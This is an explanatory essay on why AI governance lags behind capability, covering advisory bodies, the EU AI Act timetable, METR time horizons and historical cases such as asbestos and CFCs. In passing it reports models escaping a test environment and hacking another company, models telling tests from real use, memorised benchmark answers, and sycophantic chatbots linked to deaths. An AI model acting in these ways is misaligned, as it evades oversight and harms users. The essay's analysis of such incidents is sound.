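# The timing of AI governance: advisory bodies, regulators and harms that cannot be undone

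## What does it mean for AI governance to come too late?

AI governance is the laws, standards, public institutions and company practices that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Timing is one of its central problems because AI companies release much better systems every few months, legislatures usually take years to pass a major law, and some of the harms people fear from AI would be permanent. A regulator who acts only after a permanent harm can punish somebody and perhaps prevent a repeat, but cannot restore what people have lost.

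An *advisory body* is a panel or institute that assesses risks and gives advice but cannot compel anyone. A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science of AI risk with guidance from an advisory panel whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It informs the ministers who read it, but it makes no policy recommendations and places no new duties on companies. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, is a regulator.

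Governments need both advisory bodies and regulators. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in mid-2024, and one expert asked for competent authorities that "can both enforce and advise". But anyone who counts an advisory body as full governance will think governance arrived years earlier than it did.

### From warning to enforcement

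Getting from a warning to a penalty takes roughly five steps. Somebody raises the warning. An advisory body gathers evidence and advises the government. The legislature passes a law. An agency then has to find staff who understand the technology, which Bengio and colleagues list among the things public institutions find difficult. Officials can demand documents, open a case and impose a fine only after that. Governments sometimes skip a step, for instance when an existing agency applies an old law to a new product, but each remaining step adds delay.

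An institution can therefore exist in law long before it can act. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the Commission's powers to enforce it began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues. Legislators amended the rest of the timetable in 2026. The main rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems tied to products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028 (Liu 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). Dating European AI regulation to 2024 overlooks this delay of up to four years before officials can enforce the rules.

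Staffing gets less attention than legislation, and the experts in the European survey thought this was a mistake. Ojanen and colleagues asked them what would keep the AI Act useful as the technology changes. Resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84% calling them important, ahead of the power to update the rules (78%) and a technology-neutral definition of AI (61%). Only 18 people answered that question, so the exact percentages mean little. The ranking is more interesting, because EU lawmakers have put much of their effort into the Act's wording.

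### Three dates

Three dates determine how late an institution is, and people often confuse them. The *capability date* is the day an AI system can first do something dangerous. The *harm date* is the day it first harms someone by doing so. The *action date* is the day an institution first has the legal power, staff and information to respond.

*Governance lag* is the time between a risk becoming real and an institution being able to act on it. A risk is real as soon as the capability exists, even if no one has been harmed yet, so the lag runs from the capability date to the action date. The harm date falls within the lag or, with luck or good planning, after it.

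An invented case shows why the date when harm begins matters. Suppose that in January 2030 a company finishes an AI tool that can break into the computers of medical clinics. Criminals obtain it in January 2031 and use it to harm 1,000 patients a month. A regulator able to stop them is ready in January 2033. The lag is three years, and the criminals harm 24,000 patients during the last two.

If the criminals only run up charges on the patients' cards, the regulator can order refunds in 2033, and the delay mostly means a long wait and a lot of paperwork. But if they publish the patients' medical records, the regulator can't make strangers forget what they have read. In that case, each month cut from the lag would have spared 1,000 people a permanent harm.

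If nobody steals the tool but the company itself posts it online in January 2031 for anyone to copy, the decisive event takes a single day. A regulator who is ready in December 2030 can prevent it. After that day, it doesn't help for this purpose that the government is catching up, because a regulator who is ready in February 2031 is as unable to prevent the release as one who is ready in 2033.

Developers of *open-weight* models already let anyone download the trained parameters, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after its release. Not every release is harmful, but if regulators later find that one was a mistake, they cannot reverse it.

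*Irreversible harm* is harm that no later action can undo, or that takes far more to undo than to prevent. Lateness is a matter of degree when harm is reversible, but when it is irreversible, governance has come too late once the harm date has passed, however quickly the institution was moving by its own standards.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers have long complained that technology outpaces the law. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found metaphors of law struggling to keep up in writing on railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet. The tendency of technology to change faster than law and institutions is usually called the *pacing problem*, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011).

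Marchant's own chapter in that book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argues that technology is speeding up while the legal system is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, agencies have ossified and courts move very slowly. As a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others have no meaningful oversight.

Rules for AI may stop fitting the technology as it changes. Some governments decide which AI models need extra safety measures by the amount of computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model after training, by using more computing power when it answers questions. A threshold based only on training may then miss some models that need the extra measures.

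The pacing problem is a general tendency, while governance lag is a length of time in a particular case. A technology can move fast without producing a lag that matters if existing rules happen to cover it or its harms are slight. Legislating faster often fails because speed is only part of the problem, as an older argument explains.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about those effects and can still change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time, because a technology is hard to change once its effects are known. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his point that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

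Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been simple, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects show only as people build it into products and use it at scale. That same process makes the technology harder to change, because other technologies come to depend on it and must be altered too.

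Collingridge thought that prediction was hopeless but that keeping decisions correctable offered a way out of the dilemma, though people often cite it as a counsel of despair. On Croy's account, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage in the meantime and costs little to put right. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers quote the dilemma and neglect the remedies. These include keeping several technical options alive, choosing systems that tolerate error, and avoiding decisions that can't be split into small steps. Collingridge also listed the signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

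*Frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, fit that list only in part. They are expensive to build. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies have announced data centres worth hundreds of billions. But a company that runs a model only on its own servers can alter it or switch it off, whereas nobody can do that to every copy of a model once its weights have been made public. How correctable AI is therefore depends partly on how developers choose to release their models.

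Croy reasonably objects that correctability costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much to spend on it. People in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of an air pollution monitoring system they had no idea they would need. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial. Croy concludes that some ability to predict is indispensable, and that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This seems right, but Collingridge's advice still applies to permanent mistakes, which matter most here. If people can already describe such a mistake, they know something important about how bad it would be, even if they cannot say how likely it is. Croy accepts that foreseeable dangers can justify paying for correctability and developing more slowly.

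### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data leaves the public exposed.

The evidence dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, but the problem with waiting is different. Collingridge worried that a technology becomes harder to change over time. In the evidence dilemma, people may come to harm while officials are still collecting data, even if the technology remains easy to change.

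Evidence about AI reaches officials slowly, largely for reasons outside their control. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers keep private much of what they know about their training data and internal tests. Tests before release are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Even good advice is somewhat dated by the time it is read. Their report came out in February 2026 and relies on evidence published before December 2025.

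Acting too early also carries risks. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives an example of each error: the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, while two decades of inaction on social media left governments struggling with its harms. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed rules can lock early assumptions into law. Marchant, who did much to publicise the pacing problem, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that 20-year statutes for a technology nobody yet understands could be obsolete in six months. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that governance is good, because a government can close the gap by passing a rule that does nothing.

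### The parts of a lag

Liu's study of *embodied AI*, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines, divides the lag into three parts. *Observational lag* is the time it takes for the spread of a technology and its effects to become reliably visible. *Institutional lag* is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* is the time it takes for help to reach the workers or regions that have lost out. A single figure for the whole lag does not show how long each part took.

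Liu's warehouse example shows how the observational part of the lag can hide a change completely. Robots take over the carrying, while the human staff go on picking, packing and checking. Employment statistics show the same people in the same jobs. Their hours, pace and bargaining power may all have changed, but nothing in the figures would prompt a ministry to look. Coverage matters here as much as speed. An agency that responds within a week to everything it sees still has a serious lag if companies report only a small share of their robots.

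The most useful part of the scheme is its rule for when a lag ends. A response counts as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded support scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end a lag. By this standard, neither a summit declaration nor even a good expert report does.

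When to start measuring the lag is more debatable. Liu starts at a measurable change in deployment, which makes sense for a study of jobs because robots don't displace workers until they are deployed. For other dangers, that is too late. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have in-house systems more capable than anything they sell, and a dangerous capability can leak or go wrong before it reaches customers. Distributive lag also loses much of its meaning when the harm is irreversible, because support can soften the loss but not reverse it.

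Liu acknowledges that data on general-purpose robots are thin and that the argument is forward-looking. Liu does not claim that the lag always does more damage than the displacement of workers, but calls the lag a "risk multiplier" because it determines whether anyone detects the other problems in time to deal with them.

### Does the law need to keep pace at all?

Some lawyers reject the idea that regulation lags behind innovation. One participant in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues called it an old argument and "not universally true". On this view, legislators use regulation to set out a society's values, and the makers of new technology are responsible for meeting them. For example, a ban on discrimination still applies when employers start to sort applications by computer.

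Chesterman argues that existing human rights and product liability law can deal with much of what people fear from AI, including bias and unsafe products, if governments make sure that it applies. Where old wording gets in the way, as with maritime law that long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, legislators can amend it. In 2020, for example, a Dutch court ruled, without needing an AI law, that SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. According to Eguiluz and colleagues, the grounds were the system's lack of transparency and its disproportionate targeting of poor communities.

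The objection shows that governments need not write a new statute for every new technology and that a count of missing AI laws exaggerates the gap, but not that anyone will be ready to apply the existing ones. In the same survey, 81% of the experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

The Dutch ruling also came after the system had been in use. Rights and liability law mostly works after the fact, when someone who has been harmed sues and obtains a remedy. This may be good enough for harm that a court can compensate or stop. Chesterman is otherwise sympathetic to relying on existing law, but makes an exception for AI that people could neither control nor contain. The law has no agreed red lines to apply to such AI, which Chesterman regards as the main gap in the global governance of AI.

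## How far behind AI have its advisory bodies and regulators been?

Governments set up their first advisory bodies on advanced AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models until August 2026. The bodies that the United Nations and the United Kingdom have set up can still only test and advise.

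The best-known measure of how much AI changed while these institutions were forming is the *time horizon*, which the American nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests AI models from an office in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that it had about 30 staff and got most of its money from private philanthropies. The big AI companies don't give it cash, but they give it computing credits in exchange for help with testing.

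A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In simplified form, the curve is:

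p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. If b is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The model may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that they were now doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR needed new, harder tasks to get the 27-hour figure because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026).

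### What AI could do at each date

The table shows the date of each main institutional step and the longest time horizon of any model released by that date. Most of the horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also points out their wide error bars. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the 16-hour figure in May 2026, and his *Misplaced panic over AI progress* disputes what people read into it.

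| Date | Body | Step | Longest time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EU | Commission proposes the AI Act | Under 30 seconds |
| October 2023 | UN | Secretary-General sets up a High-level Advisory Body on AI | 4 minutes |
| November 2023 | UK and US | Both governments announce AI safety institutes | 4 minutes |
| August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | Between 4 and 40 minutes |
| February 2025 | UK | Government renames its institute the AI Security Institute | 40 minutes |
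| June 2025 | US | Government renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | At least an hour |
| August 2025 | UN | General Assembly creates a scientific panel | 3 hours |
| February 2026 | UN | General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members | 12 hours |
| June 2026 | EU | Commission appoints a 60-member scientific panel | At least 16 hours |
| July 2026 | UN | Panel publishes its preliminary report (1 July); governments discuss it in Geneva (6 and 7 July) | At least 16 hours |
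| July 2026 | EU | Amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems | At least 16 hours |
| August 2026 | EU | Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin | At least 16 hours |
| May 2027 | UN | Panel's next annual report | Not yet known |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | EU | Duties for high-risk systems begin | Not yet known |

The EU's timetable is the longest. More than seven years will pass between the Commission's proposal and the date the last high-risk duties take effect. Legislators originally set those duties for August 2026 and August 2027, but the amendment of July 2026 delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12.

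The UN's High-level Advisory Body recommended an international scientific panel on AI in *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, and member states agreed to create one the same month. They then took almost a year to pass the resolution that set it up and another six months to appoint its members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report about three months later. Most of the delay therefore came from the 18 months of diplomacy before the panel could start. In that time, the longest time horizon among AI models rose from less than 40 minutes to about 12 hours.

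### How much can change between two reports?

According to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a second global dialogue in New York in May 2027, 21 months after the General Assembly created the panel. If the best models' time horizons (the length of the tasks they can complete) doubled every 3.6 months throughout that period, they would double about 5.8 times and end up about 57 times as long.

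The 57-fold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. The panel's report cites a study that put it at four to seven months. Over the same period, horizons would grow 38-fold if they doubled every four months and eightfold if they doubled every seven. The first 15 months also suggest that 57 could prove too high. Horizons went from about three hours in August 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, a ninefold rise, or one doubling every 4.7 months. However, METR measured those two figures on different tasks, so comparing them is a poor way to estimate the trend.

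There is also some reason to expect the pace to increase. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted it from the public version.

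An annual report would be hard to keep current at any of these rates. Even an eightfold increase is the difference between a task that takes a person an hour and one that takes a full working day. The panel can partly avoid this problem because the UN resolution also lets it publish shorter briefs on particular topics whenever it sees a need, and it has said it will. But governments may not respond to a brief any faster than to a report.

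### Why the time horizon is not a measure of risk

A model's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards it has, what people use it for and how well potential victims can defend themselves, so a 57-fold longer time horizon would not mean 57 times as much danger. A company can lower the risk from a very capable model by restricting access to it, without changing its time horizon.

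Some of the worst harms don't require a model with a long time horizon. The UN panel's report describes chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes, and links this behaviour to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A chatbot can write such a reply in seconds, and a model can make a fake sexual image just as quickly. Models could already do both when their time horizons were a few minutes long, so an institution that tracked only time horizons would have missed both problems when they began.

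Several critics argue that the measure also exaggerates what AI can do at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that computers can score all of METR's original tasks automatically, that few of the tasks punish mistakes and that none involve dealing with other agents. Most real jobs are messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

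METR's newer results give the critics some support. It asked models to design tests for its researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress is clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is a narrower claim than many people take from METR's time horizon chart.

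Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, since an employer wants software that works every time. This is a good objection to using the chart to forecast the replacement of programmers, but it is weaker for misuse, because a criminal can try again and so could still benefit from a tool too unreliable for an employer. If each attempt at a break-in has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one works. The real odds would be lower, since failed attempts may alert the defenders.

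Tests of specific dangerous abilities are a better guide to risk. The UK's AI Security Institute runs some for hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then beat the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. One of them, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. These tests are still simulations, and the institute has been building harder ones in which defenders fight back.

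### What each body could do once it existed

The UN panel can do little more than describe the state of the science. Its members serve as individuals, its mandate excludes military uses of AI, and it may not tell governments which policies to adopt. *AI explained* (Dickinson, UN News) calls the panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory".

In its preliminary report, the panel warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. It cites two obstacles to testing that Bengio and colleagues had already described, developers' secrecy and models that can tell when they are being tested. It adds that models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests and have sometimes memorised the answers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to test. The panel says that AI testing falls short of the rigorous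 checks that independent bodies carry out on medicines and aircraft.

The panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from voluntary codes to binding laws, but little evidence on whether any of them work in practice, so counting new rules may not show how much progress has been made. It also noted that nobody can yet say with confidence how AI will affect overall employment, or how much it helps people outside governments make biological weapons.

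Little of this was new to specialists. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN panel, which takes its account of the evidence dilemma from that earlier report. But the UN can reach more countries. According to UN trade officials whose figures the panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and most of them are poorer countries with no institute of their own to consult.

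The UK institute has a more practical role because its staff can test models before their public release. Its findings have influenced official advice. After OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the institute's hardest hacking test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). An advisory body can therefore reduce harm without the power to punish, provided it has access to the models.

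The UK institute's access to models before release depends on the companies. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a group of approved partners. It had not given the UK institute the model to test, although it had given similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time the institute had missed testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic has not explained why. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist, and in June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models.

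One refusal doesn't mean the arrangement has collapsed, and at about the same time OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. But the case shows how an advisory body can fall behind without losing any staff or skill. The institute still had to learn how to test frontier models in 2023, and although it was very good at this by 2026, it could still be refused access to the models it wanted to test.

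Governments can also change what an advisory body looks for. When the UK renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on security threats and crime and would not work on bias or free speech. The US government went further that June, telling its renamed centre to focus on dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A narrower remit may well help these bodies notice a dangerous new hacking tool sooner, but it also leaves fewer people watching for discrimination. An institute's founding date is therefore a poor guide to which risks it covers now.

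Of the bodies in the table, only the European Commission has strong legal powers over AI companies. Its officials can demand information, bring in outside experts to evaluate a model and order a company to fix problems. Authorities can ultimately block a model across Europe and impose fines of up to 7% of a company's annual revenue, The Indian Express reported in September 2026. These powers far exceed those of the UN or the UK, but they mostly apply once a company brings a model to the European market. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release. When OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, it was unclear whether European officials could act.

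### Why did it take so long?

Drafting accounts for much of the EU's delay. The Commission wrote its proposal with uses such as facial recognition in mind. ChatGPT arrived while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when legislators adopted the Act they "couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". The three years between proposal and adoption were useful, because without them the Act would have contained much less about the models that now worry people most.

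The EU's delay after the Act became law is harder to excuse. It appointed its panel of scientific experts about two years later, and in September 2026 the Commission's AI safety unit had only about 40 people. Legislators have since amended the law to provide more resources. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, blames the order of the work: "Their goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later". Recruiting staff takes time, but the EU could have started before the text was final.

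The UN panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on technology policy in government, said, "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months".

Competition between states, more than a shortage of staff, helps explain why governments sometimes choose to slow down regulation. Early in 2025 President Macron of France said that Europe could end up with excellent rules and no AI companies to apply them to. In September 2026 the European Commission's president and senior officials discussed AI but were left unsure whether to tighten the rules if other countries would not. Many smaller countries are waiting for the United States and China to move first. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI that month without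 agreeing on safety measures, and bills in the US Congress had stalled.

Each government has some reason to hesitate, since strict rules in one country may send business to another, but the result can be that they all wait for one another. Competition also affects advisory bodies, even though they impose no costs on companies. If the British officials' suspicions about Mythos 5.1 are right, national rivalry can affect even testing.

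### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of the delay probably came from an honest mistake about how fast AI would change. A four-year timetable looks reasonable to a legislator who expects little change in four years, and most forecasters have expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. He reports that the general public and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have done well if given six to 18 months.

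| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, more bullish than most | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, well above the average forecast | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | A three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
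| Superforecasters | $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 (median) | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI apparently solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and had solved hundreds of other important problems by October |

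Todd gives two reasons for getting the forecasts wrong. First, AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd treated scores as if they rose in a straight line. On the kind of curve these tests follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and a model that still scores very badly may be only a year or two from scoring well. The second mistake matters for governments because an official who sees a score of 4% will naturally conclude that there is plenty of time.

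Todd scored forecasts from a period of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who underestimated progress then might overestimate it in a calmer period. Most of them correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Relying on the average forecaster would therefore have served a labour ministry reasonably well but misled an agency worried about hacking. Todd also does not trace the timetable of any law to a forecast, so the claim that bad forecasts slowed institutions down remains an inference.

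People whose job is to measure AI made the same mistake. The UK institute's staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as their hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. A legislator planning for 2028 is unlikely to predict better than specialists who had early access to the models and were still badly wrong about the current year.

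### Where institutions came early

Institutions have been on time for some things. The UK announced its institute when the best models could handle tasks of about four minutes, long before they could attack a company network on their own. When Anthropic finished the first Mythos model in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for general release, the institute already had access to it and staff who knew how to test it, so a public adviser was informed about the new danger almost as soon as it arose.

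The European Commission has an AI law to enforce in 2026 largely because its officials began work on one before most people thought it was urgent. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and its powers over general-purpose models began 64 months after the proposal. Had the EU started only when ChatGPT appeared and taken just as long, those powers would have begun in March 2028, though legislators might have moved faster under pressure. AI looked quite different at the time of the proposal, and legislators later had to rewrite part of it, which could be an argument against starting early. The effectiveness of the Commission's powers also depends on the small unit that uses them.

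## How long did earlier technologies wait for their institutions?

The wait ranged from three years to more than a century. American officials issued rules for genetic engineering in 1976, three years after scientists first warned of its risks. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, 101 years after a factory inspector described the harm its dust did to workers.

The table compares six cases by the dates of the first credible warning, the first advisory or expert body, and the first binding rule that worked. A rule counts as having worked if officials enforced it and it covered the main sources of harm. The listed treaties are dated by the year governments agreed on the text, and they took effect a year or two later.

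| Case | First credible warning | First advisory or expert body | First binding rule that worked | Wait from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973: scientists' public letter | 1974: committee at the National Institutes of Health | 1976: the institutes' guidelines | 3 years |
| Medicines (US) | 1933: federal officials ask for a stronger law | 1905: American Medical Association's council on medicines | 1938: companies must show that a drug is safe before selling it | 5 years |
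| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: paper in *Nature* | 1975: US government task force | 1978: US ban on most aerosol uses; 1987: Montreal Protocol | 4 years; 13 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945: scientists who worked on the bomb warn of an arms race | 1946: UN Atomic Energy Commission | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years |
| Asbestos (UK) | 1898: factory inspector's report | 1930: government inquiry | 1999: ban | 101 years |
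| Climate change | 1965: US presidential advisers' report | 1988: Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | None yet worldwide | 61 years so far |

Some of these dates are debatable. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a few more have built them since, so the treaty only partly worked. The Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005, set binding limits on richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but world emissions kept rising.

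The waits also understate the governance lag, because a risk can exist long before anyone warns of it. Companies sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, for about four decades before anyone knew they could damage the ozone layer.

Measured in years, AI's institutions don't look especially slow. The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models less than four years after ChatGPT's release, about as long as American agencies took to ban CFCs in most aerosols. But a four-year wait matters much more for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The asbestos that Britain banned in 1999 was the same mineral that the inspector had seen in 1898, and a good rule from 1931 would still have suited it in 1960. The longest time horizon of any AI model rose at least 240-fold between November 2023 and August 2026.

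### Why asbestos took a century

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards. One of them, Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, begins in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers in 1906. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

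The British government did not hold a proper inquiry into asbestos until 1930. The inquiry examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Ministers introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations within a year, but officials brought two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. The regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process and excluded the workers who installed asbestos insulation, who faced greater danger.

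The 1931 regulations are a problem for Liu's rule that a governance lag ends when a response changes an enforceable obligation. They changed one, so by that rule the lag ended 68 years before the ban. The rule should give little weight to obligations that officials could enforce but don't.

Gee and Greenberg also describe a trap they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after a worker breathes the dust. By the time doctors had measured the harm from one period, factories had become less dusty, and managers could say that the figures reflected past conditions. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years or more. AI developers can make the same reply after a few months if they have replaced the model that was studied.

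The delay in banning asbestos did great harm. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in Europe over 35 years from past exposure. According to a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when most experts accepted that it caused the cancer mesothelioma, instead of in 1993.

### What did the fast cases have in common?

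People who look for lessons in the faster cases usually point to a small number of producers, available substitutes, scientists who controlled the work, and a disaster that everyone could see, but none of the cases had all four.

Few companies made CFCs. DuPont alone had a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. A reader's comment under that essay quotes Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, on the 38 companies that made the chemicals: "You can put them all in one room". Frontier AI is similar, because few companies can afford to train the best models. The similarity ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model, while people who bought hairspray could not use it to make more CFCs.

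Having few producers also helps much less when they are rival governments. Only a handful of states could build nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but they still took until 1968 to agree on a treaty to stop others from getting the weapons. AI partly resembles both cases, because a few companies make the leading models, but the American and Chinese governments also see those models as a source of national power.

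Substitutes made the American aerosol ban easy. Officials started with uses they called non-essential, such as hairspray and deodorant, and left refrigeration until later. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) recounts that some manufacturers advertised CFC-free sprays so successfully that almost every American company had switched before the ban. Regulators therefore deserve only part of the credit for keeping the wait to four years. The paper dates the ban to 1978, while the European Environment Agency gives 1977, the year American agencies proposed it.

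But harmful products can stay in use long after substitutes are available. Most European countries kept CFCs in their aerosols for years after the American ban, even though European companies were selling CFC-free versions in the United States. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s, and substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg explain that these substitutes spread slowly because asbestos cartels worked against them and the low price of asbestos left out the cost of the illness it caused.

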